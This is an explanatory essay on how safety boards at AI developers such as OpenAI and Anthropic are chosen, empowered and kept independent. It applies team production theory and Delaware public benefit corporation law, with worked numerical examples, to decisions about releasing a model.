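# Choosing, removing and protecting the independence of safety boards at AI developers

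## What a safety board at an AI developer is

A safety board is a body inside or directly above an AI developer whose task is to check the company's executives on safety. Its members may be directors of the company, trustees of a separate organisation with special rights over it, or outside experts who meet a few times a year. When the executives want to train or release a model, the members should ask whether it is safe enough, and on some boards they can block the training or release.

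The best-known examples come from two companies with unusual legal structures. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit still oversees it, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a trust with power over its board. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, by law professors Fan and Nguyen (2025), traces both designs, and that of Elon Musk's company xAI, to worries about AI safety.

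The idea has since spread. In September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The one-page text calls for board-level committees to review the results of outside audits, but it contains no penalties or deadline, according to Asianet Newsable's *Mag 7 Voices*. On 3 December the White House announced that the signatories would aim to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The committees' stated job is to review compliance with the accord, which is much less than a power to stop a model.

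### Some company law

Stockholders own a company and normally elect its board of directors, usually with one vote per share. They can elect other directors if they dislike how the company is run. The board sets the company's direction and appoints and dismisses the chief executive, who runs it from day to day. Fan and Nguyen point out that investors in startups financed by venture capital firms insist on board seats to reduce their risk, and often hold most of the votes as well. The board therefore answers to the investors. Members of the public whom the product might harm have no vote.

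Directors owe a fiduciary duty, which is a legal obligation to act for the company and its stockholders rather than for themselves. Its two main parts are loyalty, which forbids directors to steer a contract to a firm they secretly own, and care, which forbids them to approve a merger without learning its terms. Courts in Delaware, where OpenAI's company and Anthropic are both incorporated, rarely second-guess a business decision that informed and disinterested directors made in good faith. They also recognise a duty of oversight, which directors can breach by ignoring serious warnings. Directors owe these duties to the company no matter who put them on the board, and they are not delegates of whoever elected them.

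A company's charter and bylaws set its rules. The charter, which the company files with the state, sets out its purpose, its classes of shares and the votes each class carries. The bylaws contain working rules, such as how to call a meeting and how many directors must attend. Changing the charter generally requires a board decision and a stockholder vote, while boards can often amend bylaws on their own. A safety board's powers are therefore more secure in the charter than in the bylaws, and more secure in either than in a blog post.

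A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must consider more than stockholders' returns. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, lists three things its directors must balance: stockholders' financial interests, the interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated purpose, which is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Delaware's statute does not specify how much weight each should get. Directors have legal cover to give up revenue for safety, but they usually also have it when they give revenue more weight.

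OpenAI's operating company, OpenAI Group, is also a public benefit corporation. Before the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed its restructuring in October 2025, they obtained a commitment that its directors would consider only the company's mission when deciding questions of safety and security, rather than balancing it against stockholders' returns as they do on other questions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, regards this as the most important concession that the two officials won.

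### Four kinds of body

The most conventional kind of safety board is a committee of the board of directors, a group of directors to whom the full board gives a defined task. Anthropic has a safety and risk committee of this kind. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Unlike outsiders, committee members have a director's vote and access to the company's records. But the full board created the committee and can change its members or narrow its task unless the charter or a contract provides otherwise. Fan and Nguyen want the law to require AI startups to have a safety committee, which would at least prevent boards from abolishing it.

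A nonprofit board or trust above the company gets its power from special shares or contract rights. Examples are the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company. Members of these bodies can put a mission ahead of profit with less legal difficulty than company directors can, because investors did not elect them and their first duty is not to investors. The categories can overlap. For example, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a board committee, but it belongs to the Foundation's board rather than the company's.

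An advisory ethics board is a group of outsiders who give the company their opinions but hold no shares and have no vote. If the company ignores them, they can complain publicly or resign. The company can usually dissolve the board at any time. Google and Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras for the police, have both tried such boards.

The last type is the management group, made up of employees who report directly or indirectly to the chief executive. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release, according to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). Such a group probably knows more about the models than any outside director will. Its weakness is that executives control its budget and its place in the company.

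In late summer 2026, Google began moving a responsibility team of roughly 90 people out of DeepMind, its AI laboratory, and into global affairs, closer to the staff who handle lobbying and public policy. *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reports that some inside the company feared the move would make the team less independent and less able to spot risks in new models. Even if the fear proves unfounded, a body that executives can move in a reorganisation is a safety board only in a loose sense, because it advises the people a safety board is there to check.

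### A ladder of powers

A body's name is a poor guide to its powers. "Oversight" can mean anything from a quarterly meeting to a veto, so it helps to rank the possible powers by how much control they give over the company, starting with the weakest.

1. *To advise.* The members give an opinion and the executives may disregard it. Most advisory ethics boards have this power and no other.
2. *To be informed.* The members have a right to see test results and incident reports, ideally before a decision and not after it. This sounds minor, but nobody can object to a release that they first hear about from the press.
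3. *To delay a release.* Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's committee, testified in court that it had twice formally requested a delay, and that its requests for more data had held up other models, as Not For Private Gain recounts.
4. *To forbid a release.* The same committee can halt a model even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds, according to Stokel-Walker.
5. *To appoint and remove directors.* The OpenAI Foundation can do this for every seat on the company's board. Anthropic's trust can do it for a majority of seats.
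6. *To dismiss the chief executive.* In an ordinary company this belongs to the board of directors. OpenAI's board did it in November 2023, and Sam Altman was back in the job within days.

A body can hold a higher-ranking power without holding the ones below it, and people are most often confused by the difference between appointing directors and forbidding a release. Suppose that Anthropic's trustees believe a model is too dangerous to release next week. Their share lets them elect directors but not block the release. They must find out about the danger in time and then persuade the directors they elected, who according to Stokel-Walker hold four of the seven seats. Those four owe their duties to the company and have to balance the three interests of a public benefit corporation, so they may listen to the trustees and honestly disagree. If the other three directors favor release, only one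 of the four has to join them for it to be approved by four votes to three.

The trustees could then remove the directors who let them down, find replacements willing to serve, and wait for the new majority to instruct the chief executive or dismiss him. By then, customers might have had the model for weeks. Anthropic says the trust also advises the board and the leadership, but advice is the weakest power a safety board can have. It is also not obvious that a release would go to the board at all. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate for that.

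Even so, the power to appoint directors is not weak. A chief executive who knows that trustees choose most of the board has good reason to consult them early, and trustees who choose careful directors may never need to intervene. Appointments take longer than a veto to have an effect, but they influence everything the company does rather than a single decision. A veto without the power to appoint is also fragile, because whoever appoints the people who hold it can look for more agreeable people next time.

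### Who has what in late 2026

The table is current as of early December 2026. "Undisclosed" means that the company has not published the information. "Not checked" means that the entry is not based on any company document, so it is not evidence that the company lacks a power or conceals one.

| Developer | Bodies with a safety role | Who elects and removes directors | Who can stop a release | Basis |
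|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board; Safety Advisory Group (management) | The Foundation, for all seats | The committee (exact scope undisclosed); otherwise the chief executive decides | OpenAI; Stokel-Walker; Not For Private Gain |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust; safety and risk committee of the board | The trust, for a majority; a general stockholder vote, in which the founders hold 50.1%, for the rest | Unclear from the prospectus; committee's powers not checked | Anthropic; Stokel-Walker; KSL |
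| Google | Responsibility team (management); board committee to meet under the accord | Not checked | Not checked | DIGITIMES; CNA |
| Meta | Board committee to meet under the accord | Not checked | Not checked | CNA |
| Microsoft | Not checked; did not sign the accord | Not checked | Not checked | Asianet Newsable |
| xAI (part of SpaceX) | Board committee of SpaceX to meet under the accord | Not checked | Not checked | CNA; Asianet Newsable |

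OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the accord too, so the January target also applies to them.

On paper, OpenAI's arrangement gives the nonprofit the most power, because it controls both directors and releases. It is hard to tell how much that power means in practice. OpenAI has not explained publicly what it counts as a "safety and security" matter, so outsiders cannot tell which decisions need the committee's approval. *Not For Private Gain* also found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone whose job is to help it oversee the company. In addition, the nonprofit and the company share most of their directors. Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sit only on the Foundation's board. The Foundation appointed Christiano to its board and to the committee in September 2026, and he attends the company's board as an observer without a vote.

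At Anthropic, by contrast, a body separate from the company's board elects most of the directors, and the public record is vague about who would make the final decision about a dangerous model.

### Three questions

An invented case shows why it matters who appoints the members of a safety board, who can remove them, and whom they are independent of.

Suppose an AI developer plans to release a model on Monday. Late tests suggest that it will sometimes help a user break into hospital computer networks, and the safety staff want three more weeks. A rival released a similar model a few days ago, and the chief executive wants to go ahead. The developer's safety board, a committee of three directors, has the power to forbid the release.

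If the chief executive picked all three members, he probably picked people who see risk much as he does, and they may never use their veto. If somebody else picked them but the chief executive's allies on the board can replace them after a no vote, the company can still release the model, and members who foresee this may persuade themselves that the test results are acceptable. Even members with secure seats and no ties to the chief executive may have a stake in the release. One might hold a large block of the company's shares, and another might run a firm that has been waiting months for the model. Both would be independent of management, but they would still lose something by voting no, and the hospitals would have had no part in choosing any of the three.

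## Team production theory and the board as mediator

Each of the three committee members in the hospital example was independent of the chief executive, but any of them could still have had a stake in the release. Team production theory explains why people who build a company together might want to give the final say to somebody without such a stake. Blair and Stout (1999), in *A Team Production Theory of Corporate Law*, developed the theory for ordinary listed companies, mostly with disputes about money in mind. Their argument matters for safety boards because it gives a reason for a board to be independent even if its directors are no wiser than the company's executives.

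Blair and Stout argue against the usual view that stockholders own a company and directors work for them. Economists describe this as a relationship between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who is hired to do it. A homeowner who hires someone to sell her house cannot easily tell whether he is trying hard, and on the usual view stockholders have the same trouble with directors. Blair and Stout object that much of the work in a company has no obvious principal. They give their own article as an example. Two people wrote it, neither worked for the other, and they knew better than any supervisor could which of them should do what.

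### Why joint work is hard to reward

The term "team production" comes from a 1972 paper by the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz. They applied it to work that uses several kinds of resources, belonging to more than one person, to make a product that is not a sum of parts each contributor made separately. Their example, which Blair recounts in *Boards of Directors as Mediating Hierarchs*, was two movers loading a truck. Neither can do the job alone, and someone watching the truck fill up cannot tell which of them is lifting more. Blair and Stout prefer the example of a group developing a drug. One researcher finds the active ingredient, others work out how to make and purify it, and another tests for side effects. If the drug sells, nobody can say how much of the revenue each of them earned, because there would have been no revenue if any one of them had been missing.

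The contributors also cannot take back what they have put in. A firm-specific investment is effort, skill or money that loses much of its value if the contributor leaves the firm. A marketing specialist may spend years learning about one company's products and customers. An investor's cash can be used elsewhere only until the company spends it on wages or specialised equipment. One stockholder can usually sell her shares at a reasonable price, but if all of them tried to sell at once, they would lose much of their money. People who have made such investments are vulnerable to one another because none of them can leave without a loss.

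Blair and Stout think it can be impossible to write a contract that protects team members by setting out everyone's duties and rewards when the work is complex, continuous or uncertain. The team could instead use one of two simple rules for dividing the profits, but both work badly. If the members fix their shares in advance, each member's share stays the same however hard they work, so each has a reason to shirk and rely on the others' efforts. If they wait and divide the profits afterwards, each has a reason to waste time and money fighting for a larger share.

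Blair finds both problems in the history of Market Basket, a New England grocery chain. The brothers George and Telemachus Demoulas ran it together in the 1950s and 1960s, apparently on the understanding that their two families would share the wealth equally. George died young, and none of his children joined the business. Telemachus expanded it, and courts later found that he had moved some of its wealth into firms that only his side of the family owned. His son Arthur T. became chief executive in 2008. When the board dismissed him in June 2014, thousands of employees and customers boycotted the stores. By some estimates, the boycott cost more than $10 million a day until the families made a deal in late August.

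Blair, who admits she has no inside information, guesses that George's children were holding on to the original half share while Telemachus's children thought decades of work had earned them more. That is plausible, although family feuds tend to have other causes too. Market Basket was also a closely held company, and the theory mainly describes other kinds.

### An example with numbers

An invented example (Blair and Stout give no numerical one) shows how shirking arises and what a mediator could do about it. Suppose two engineers, Ana and Ben, split everything they produce equally. Each can add 10 to the joint output by working, which takes effort they value at 6. If both work, they produce 20 with effort valued at 12, so together they are 8 better off.

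When Ana decides whether to work, however, she compares her cost of 6 with her half of the 10 she would add, which is only 5. Working leaves her worse off by 1 whatever Ben does. The table shows what each of them ends up with.

| | Ben works | Ben shirks |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana works** | Ana 4, Ben 4 | Ana −1, Ben 5 |
| **Ana shirks** | Ana 5, Ben −1 | Ana 0, Ben 0 |

Ben is in the same position, so neither works and they lose the surplus of 8. The incentive to work is even weaker in a larger team. With ten equal partners, Ana would keep only 1 of every 10 she added.

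Promising to work does not help if nobody can tell who broke the promise. A total output of 10 shows that one of them shirked, but not which one. Suppose they hand the output to a mediator, Carla. If the total is 20, she gives each of them 10. If it is 10, she gives all of it to the person she believes did the work. If Carla is always right, a worker ends up with 4 (10 minus 6) and a shirker gets nothing, so both of them work.

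If Carla is only guessing, a shirker with a hardworking partner collects the 10 half the time. He averages 5, the same as under the equal split, so he still does better by shirking. She has to be right more than 60 percent of the time for the shirker to expect less than the 4 he could have had by working. The threshold is the same for somebody whose partner shirks, because he needs better than a 60 percent chance of receiving the 10 to cover his cost of 6 from working.

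A mediator therefore needs control of the output, so that she can withhold it, and information that the total output does not reveal, such as who was at work or whose designs the team used. Blair and Stout argue that people inside a company know more about the circumstances of a dispute than a court would. They also concede that a board may be badly informed, and they do not specify how much it has to know.

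Carla also has to be independent of Ana and Ben. If Ana could replace her, she might give Ana 15 of the 20. Ben would then get 5 for work that costs him 6, so he would stop working. The shares do not have to be fair, though. If Ana gets 13 and Ben gets 7, Ben still gains by working. Blair and Stout say that in real companies, too, each member needs to do a little better than he could elsewhere, but above that minimum the division can be very unequal and may depend on who has more political power.

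### From a boss to a board

Alchian and Demsetz proposed to prevent shirking by making one member of the team a monitor. The monitor pays the others the wage they could earn elsewhere and keeps whatever is left over, which gives her a strong reason to catch anyone who shirks. Blair and Stout accept their account of the problem but reject this solution because it assumes that the other members are interchangeable. A worker who will never earn more than the going wage has no reason to spend years acquiring skills that only one firm can use.

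In 1982 another economist, Bengt Holmström, concluded that no contract could prevent shirking if nobody can monitor individuals and the team shares out everything it produces. Punishing everyone whenever output falls short might work. Ana and Ben, for example, could agree to receive nothing unless they produce the full 20. But then somebody outside the team has to take the 10 that they forfeit when one of them shirks, and she profits from their failure. She could pay Ben 5 to stay at home, which is more than the 4 he would make by working, and keep the other 5. Whoever receives the forfeited money should therefore have no control over the work. Blair and Stout give this role to the company itself, a legal person that holds the profits until the board pays them out.

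Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales came closest to the idea of a mediator. Their 1998 model assumes that every member must make an investment in the venture that they cannot recover. Suppose Ana and Ben are the members, and Ana owns the venture. Ben will invest less because Ana can keep all the profit beyond the minimum needed to keep him from leaving. Ana may also invest less, because she can make money by threatening to sell the venture, including Ben's investment, to someone else. Both may do better if they give control to an outsider who invests nothing, receives a nominal share of the output and can dismiss either of them.

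Blair and Stout added that this outsider can be found in company law. They call the outsider the "mediating hierarch", a role that the board of directors fills in a public company. People who form such a company give up control over both their contributions and the company's output because the others would not commit themselves otherwise. They may later regret it. In 1985, for example, Apple's board took day-to-day management away from Steve Jobs, who had co-founded the company.

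The board seldom has to use this power. Managers and staff settle most disputes themselves, partly because they would rather not leave the decision to directors who may be erratic or ill-informed. Knowing that the board could dismiss her is usually enough to stop an executive from paying herself a huge salary while profits fall.

Blair and Stout describe the arrangement as second-best and do not claim that boards are especially good at the job. They say that even a lazy board that wastes half the gains from joint work can be worth having, because the alternative might be a controlling owner whom the others trust so little that they invest almost nothing. They also mention a report that teams of men who hauled boats upriver in pre-communist China hired somebody to whip any of them who flagged.

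### How well the theory fits the law

Blair and Stout were describing the law as well as making a recommendation, and their best evidence is that stockholders cannot give directors orders. Even if stockholders voted unanimously for a dividend, the board would not have to pay it. In *Auer v. Dressel* (1954), New York's highest court held that directors did not have to act on a stockholder resolution demanding a dismissed officer's reinstatement. An agent has to obey her principal, so directors look more like trustees than agents. Bratton's *Team Production Revisited* (2021) adds that a board gets its authority directly from the state when the company is formed, before it issues any shares.

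Judges' reluctance to second-guess business decisions also fits the theory. Courts have let directors give company money to charity, reject profitable strategies that would hurt the local community, and fight off takeover bids well above the market price. In *Unocal*, a 1985 takeover case, Delaware's Supreme Court said that directors could consider a bid's effect on creditors, customers, employees and perhaps even the community.

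Stockholders can sue directors on the company's behalf, but mostly for things like self-dealing, which hurt everyone on the team. Any damages go to the company rather than to the stockholders. When a company is close to insolvency, stockholders may favor reckless gambles because they have little left to lose. Once it is insolvent, creditors can also sue on its behalf.

*Revlon*, decided by the same court the year after *Unocal*, is harder to reconcile with the theory. It held that once the break-up of a company was inevitable, its directors had to get the best price for the stockholders. Later decisions applied this to cases where one person or group was about to acquire a majority of the votes. Blair and Stout count this exception in their favor, arguing that a board under a controlling owner can no longer mediate. Their reading is ingenious, but if both the rule and its exception count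 as support for the theory, it is difficult to test against court decisions.

Blair and Stout accept that the theory is mainly about companies with widely scattered stockholders. In a closely held company, a few investors choose the directors and often run the business as well, so the usual principal-agent model fits better. They put listed companies that one holder or group effectively controls in the same category, which matters a good deal for AI developers.

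### Objections

The theory never became the standard view. Bratton thinks this is because most scholars of company law care above all about holding managers to account, while Blair and Stout care more about encouraging people to invest in a firm. He considers the choice between these priorities a judgment call, and thinks an accurate description of companies needs both.

Only stockholders vote for directors, which is awkward for the theory. Blair and Stout answer that the vote has little effect when ownership is scattered. A small investor has no good reason to study the candidates, and the board nominates them and spends the company's money asking for votes, so boards in effect elect themselves. Blair and Stout also argue that someone has to elect directors, and stockholders at least tend to want the same thing, a higher share price, while an election among lenders, executives and staff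 would be chaotic. Stockholders also deal with the company less often than those groups do and have fewer other ways to protect themselves.

These replies are easiest to reconcile if the vote is a safety net, too weak to steer a board but strong enough to replace a disastrous one. Blair and Stout describe it in those terms. Bratton is sympathetic but does not expect the explanation to satisfy anyone who believes that directors work for stockholders.

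A more serious problem is that directors do not know what to aim for. Blair and Stout want them to serve the joint welfare of everyone with a firm-specific investment, but do not explain how to weigh a loss to one group against a gain to another. Michael Jensen, one of the economists behind the principal-agent view, warned that when managers serve many masters, all of the masters end up worse off. The share price at least gives managers a single number. Bratton replies that under team production theory the share price remains an imperfect report card, measuring only the stockholders' part of what the company produces. This is a reasonable way to judge a board after the fact, but it is less help to a director who has to choose between two groups.

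Stephen Bainbridge, a law scholar, has a related worry that directors will find it easier to misbehave if they are allowed to consider everybody's interests. Gubler, in *Testing the Normative Desirability of the Mediating Hierarch*, part of a 2015 symposium on the theory, points out that Bainbridge otherwise trusts boards with almost everything. It is odd to defer to directors when they consider stockholders but expect misconduct when they consider the whole firm.

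Gubler agrees with Blair and Stout about who makes the decisions in a public company, but thinks they are almost certainly wrong about how. Delaware's courts tell directors to maximise stockholders' profit. Judges rarely enforce this, but Gubler argues that other pressures do. Companies pay executives in shares, lawyers remind boards of the norm, and directors who let the share price fall may face a takeover. He also cites the common explanation of the financial crisis, that bank executives took excessive risks because they were too focused on profits for stockholders.

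Blair and Stout had already noticed stockholders gaining power in 1999, when pension funds and investment companies were buying large blocks of shares and unions were in decline. They saw this as a change in bargaining power within the team, which directors were bound to reflect. That keeps the theory consistent, but a board that simply follows the balance of power does little mediating. Bratton still finds the model a good description after two more decades in which stockholders gained power. He cites separate economic work by Jeremy Stein on how stock market pressure leads managers to invest too little for the long term, which is the damage Blair and Stout would expect.

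Scholars also disagree about how many boards have been independent enough to mediate. John Coates argued in 1999 that hardly any were. Gubler thinks the number is probably much larger now, because reforms that followed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made independent directors standard at listed companies.

Gubler leaves open whether the theory might be good advice even where it describes firms poorly. He proposes looking at what founders choose when the law lets them, as Delaware's does for limited liability companies, a more flexible legal form. If many chose an independent board with a duty to the whole firm, that would support the theory. He cites Mohsen Manesh's finding that about half of the publicly traded limited liability companies and similarly flexible partnerships had removed their directors' fiduciary duties altogether. But the founders may have done that to let directors balance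 interests or to let them enrich themselves, and Gubler did not run the test that would distinguish these motives.

Blair and Stout raise the remaining objection: "If directors are despots, why should they be benevolent?" Part of their answer is that directors want to keep their seats and be invited onto other boards, so they have to keep every important group content enough to stay. The law also forbids directors from taking the company's money for themselves, and people who cannot profit from betraying a trust may decide to honor it. Henry Hansmann had given a similar explanation for why donors trust nonprofits.

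Blair and Stout put more weight on character in a later article, *Director Accountability and the Mediating Role of the Corporate Board* (2001). They draw on social science research about people who behave in a trustworthy way even when nobody would punish them for doing otherwise, and argue that such behavior depends heavily on social signals. If so, it matters whom a company picks as directors and what everyone around them treats as the purpose of the job.

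Of these motives, the wish to hold the team together is probably the most dependable, but it leads directors to favor whoever could do the most damage by leaving. OpenAI's staff used this kind of pressure in November 2023 when they threatened to leave. Directors who act out of good character don't have this bias, but a charter can't guarantee good character.

### An AI developer as a team

Blair, Stout, Gubler and Bratton were not writing about AI developers, so applying the theory to one is an inference. But an AI model looks like a clear case of joint output, because it takes research ideas, engineering, data, money and a lot of computing power, and nobody can say what share of its revenue is due to the person who fixed a fault in the training code.

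It is less obvious who belongs to the team. Investors do, because they can't recover money the company has already spent on training a model. Founders do too, because they have usually put in years of work and staked their reputations. Researchers are a mixed case. Their knowledge of one company's systems and their working relationships there are firm-specific, but a rival would pay well for much of what else they know. Some may also have turned down other jobs because they believed a developer's promises about safety, a sacrifice that loses its point if the company drops those promises.

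A computing supplier may or may not be a team member. Blair and Stout name managers, employees and stockholders as members and leave open who else belongs. Bratton suggests looking at how well a contract already protects the contributor. A long-term lender hardly counts as a member because it can enforce a nearly complete contract in court, but a supplier of goods made specially for one customer might. On that test, a cloud company that rents out standard chips by the hour is not a team member. A company that builds a data centre to a single developer's design, hoping for years of orders, probably is, unless the developer has guaranteed to pay whatever happens.

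These people can have conflicting interests in a release decision. In the hospital example, a three-week delay would cost investors revenue and might leave a supplier with idle machines. The founders would fall behind their rival. A researcher who joined because the company promised to be careful would lose more if the release went ahead without the delay. If the founders can always overrule her, she has little reason to rely on the promise, and the next researcher like her may not join. This is Ben's problem when Ana controls the mediator, except that the dispute is about risk as well as money.

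The remedy also applies to safety boards. In 2001 Blair and Stout wrote that no group with a stake in a company, including the stockholders, should be able to control its board directly. Extending that rule to a safety board is an inference, and so is the more specific rule that no single team member should be able to appoint, pay or dismiss its members.

In the hospital example, a chief executive who picked the members, or whose allies could replace them, had little to fear from their veto. Giving every group its own nominee would not solve this. Blair and Stout observe that directors elected by particular groups fight for their constituents, as legislators do. A committee with one member for the founders, one for the investors and one for the staff would bargain over a release, and the result would depend on who had the votes.

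A mediator's pay can lead them to share the interests of one side. Rajan and Zingales gave their outsider only a nominal share, and Blair and Stout expect directors to receive a fixed fee or perhaps some company stock. Stock seems a poor choice for a safety board. If share-based pay pulls ordinary boards towards stockholders, as Gubler argues, it should have at least as much effect on someone deciding whether to hold back a lucrative product. A fixed fee that no single member can raise or cut would fit the theory better.

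OpenAI and Anthropic both differ from the kind of company Blair and Stout had in mind. The Foundation elects all of OpenAI's directors and the trust elects most of Anthropic's, so neither board is free from control in the way the theory requires. The theory can still apply if the mediator is the body above the board, but then the same questions arise about who appoints, pays and dismisses the Foundation's directors and Anthropic's trustees.

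Both companies are also public benefit corporations, so their directors have to balance several interests without set weights. Gubler's complaint that the law ties boards to stockholders' profit therefore applies less to them, while the complaint about the missing criterion applies more.

OpenAI's commitment to decide safety questions by its mission alone partly avoids this difficulty. A director who follows that rule is closer to a judge applying a standard, and is no longer a mediator. If tests show that a model is too dangerous, she should not offer the investors a shorter delay as a compromise. Team production theory still explains why no founder or investor should control her, but it does not supply the standard. Without one, a mediator would have no reason to stop a release that every team member wanted, even if it might harm the hospitals.

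## The public and other people outside the firm

Outside stakeholders are people or organisations that a company affects but that are not members of its team. The general public is by far the largest group. Hospitals that a dangerous model might expose to attack are also outside stakeholders, because they have put no money or work into the company that makes it and will get none of its profits. A mediator can be fair to every team member and still approve a release that leaves outside stakeholders much worse off.

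### Who counts as a team member

Blair and Stout accept that the team can include a local community as well as the people who work for a company or own part of it. The community can be a member if it makes a firm-specific investment, for example by building roads or schools to meet the company's needs. They also quote Frank Abrams, the chairman of Standard Oil of New Jersey, who in 1946 described the goal of a modern corporation as a balance among stockholders, employees, customers and "the public at large".

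Blair and Stout's own definition is narrower than his and covers only people who have made firm-specific investments. In their 2001 article, they describe these groups as bearing some of the company's leftover risk and having a claim on its leftover earnings. A member of the public may bear a lot of risk from a dangerous model but has no claim on what it earns.

This test gives some odd results when applied to an AI developer. Suppose a town builds a road and an electrical substation for a developer's data centre. The money it has spent makes the town a team member, but it also means the town will want the data centre to stay busy and may well favor a quick release. If somebody breaks into the network of a hospital in another country with the model's help, that hospital is not a team member. A hospital that has rebuilt its patient records around the model might be both a team member and a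 victim.

The two groups also differ in whether they consented. Team members agreed to let the board decide, and they can leave, though they give something up by doing so. The foreign hospital never agreed to this and has no way to opt out.

Blair and Stout do not claim to solve this problem. They argue that giving other stakeholders more control over directors would not make companies more efficient, but they leave open whether fairness might justify it. They would rather see aggrieved stakeholders use economic pressure and bad publicity. They also assume that external laws, such as a minimum wage, limit what a board can do. The problem becomes serious only when someone relies on their kind of board to protect the public where no such law exists.

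### An example of external harm

Suppose releasing a model would bring the team $100 million and cause outsiders an expected loss of $300 million, net of any benefits they get from the model. The company expects to pay only $20 million of that loss in damages.

The team therefore gains 80 and outsiders lose 280 after compensation, so society as a whole loses 200. A mediator who serves the team does her job well by approving the release, because she can divide the 80 so that every member is better off. Without a mediator, a quarrelsome team might have delayed the release by accident.

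The company's share of the loss can be this small even if the law makes it liable for everything. Suppose the expected loss of 300 comes from a 1 percent chance of an accident that costs 30,000. If the company has only 2,000 to pay with, and its stockholders do not have to cover the rest, its expected payment is 1 percent of 2,000, or 20.

The table shows how the decision changes under other rules.

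| Rule | What the decision-maker weighs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A mediator serves the team alone | Gain of 100 against damages of 20 | Approves; the team gains 80 |
| The company is fully liable and able to pay | Gain of 100 against damages of 300 | Refuses; the team would lose 200 |
| Directors must count outsiders' losses in full | Team's gain of 80 against outsiders' loss of 280 | Refuses; society would lose 200 |
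| Somebody holds a veto for outsiders | Outsiders' loss of 280 | Refuses |

Liability can work without covering all of the harm, because the team loses interest once expected damages exceed 100, a third of the harm. But for expected damages to exceed 100 when the risk is 1 percent, the company would need more than 10,000 in assets or insurance, five times what it has. Liability is therefore least reliable for rare accidents whose damages exceed what the company can pay.

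A duty to outsiders works only if directors give it enough weight. If they count each dollar of outsiders' loss as 25 cents, the loss of 280 counts as 70, which is less than the gain of 80, so they approve the release. If they count each dollar as a third of a dollar, the loss counts as about 93 and they refuse. The tipping point is 80 divided by 280, or roughly 29 cents.

A veto does not depend on the directors' weights, but it can block too much. A veto holder who cares only about outsiders would block a release worth 1,000 to the team because outsiders would lose 10. If the team could pay for consent, it would pay the 10 and go ahead. In the original case, it could offer at most its gain of 80, which would not cover the loss of 280. Allowing payment leads to the right decision in both cases in theory, but in practice somebody would have to negotiate for millions of people and pass the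 money on to them, and that negotiator would also need oversight.

Too much caution can also hurt people outside the firm. McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, point out that AI may bring society large benefits as well as large harms, and that the developer will not receive all of the benefits or suffer all of the harms. If a model speeds up medical research, a delay hurts patients who have never heard of the company. Someone who represents the public has to consider those patients too, so the number of releases she blocks is a poor measure of how well she represents the public.

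### The balancing duty and who can enforce it

Directors of a public benefit corporation must already balance three things, one of which is the interests of outsiders. Under this arrangement, the directors themselves represent the public, and only stockholders can sue them over how they balance those interests.

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter states that directors owe no duty to a person merely because the company's conduct affects that person. Plaintiffs suing to enforce the balancing requirement must own, individually or together, at least 2 percent of the company's outstanding shares. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the minimum is 2 percent or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

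Before a listing, the stockholders of a company worth $100 billion would need shares worth $2 billion to sue. Afterwards they would need only $2 million worth. Going public lowers this threshold for Anthropic's stockholders in the same way, and a charity worried about AI could conceivably buy enough shares to qualify. It would have to buy them early, though, because a stockholder who sues on a Delaware company's behalf must generally have owned shares when the disputed decision took place.

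Stockholders who get into court still face a strong defence. Under the Delaware Code, a director satisfies the duty if her decision was informed and disinterested and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares in the company is not by itself a conflict of interest. In the example, the directors who valued outsiders' losses at a quarter of their full amount would probably be as safe from liability as those who valued them at a third, although only the second group would have protected the public.

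Even directors who fail this test may not have to pay damages. Delaware lets companies excuse directors from damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty. A failure to balance does not count as disloyalty or bad faith unless the director has a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise.

The first written decision on how this duty applies to a change of control came in July 2026, according to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). The Delaware Court of Chancery's decision in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P* (2026) concerned MPower Financing, which lends to international students. MPower was short of cash, and two of its lenders offered more cash in return for the right to convert their loans into shares at $2.25 each, compared with the $15.50 investors had paid in 2021. The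 conversion would have raised the lenders' stake in the company from about 25 percent to about 85 percent.

Other stockholders sued because they thought the committee of directors that approved the deal had not looked hard enough for a better one. At an ordinary company, the *Revlon* rule would have required the directors to seek the best price for stockholders. The court held that the rule could not apply to directors who must balance three interests. It dismissed the case because the plaintiffs complained only about the price and did not allege that the committee failed to inform itself about the other two interests.

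The decision lets directors accept less money for the sake of safety but does not require it. Cooley points out that MPower won without having to prove it had balanced anything. The most useful part for the public may be the requirement that directors inform themselves. A stockholder who could show that a board approved a model without asking whom it might hurt would probably have a better case than the plaintiffs in *Drakes Landing*, but a board that read the safety tests and released the model anyway would be hard to challenge. These predictions are guesses, because case law on these directors' duties is still scarce, as the law firm Weil notes.

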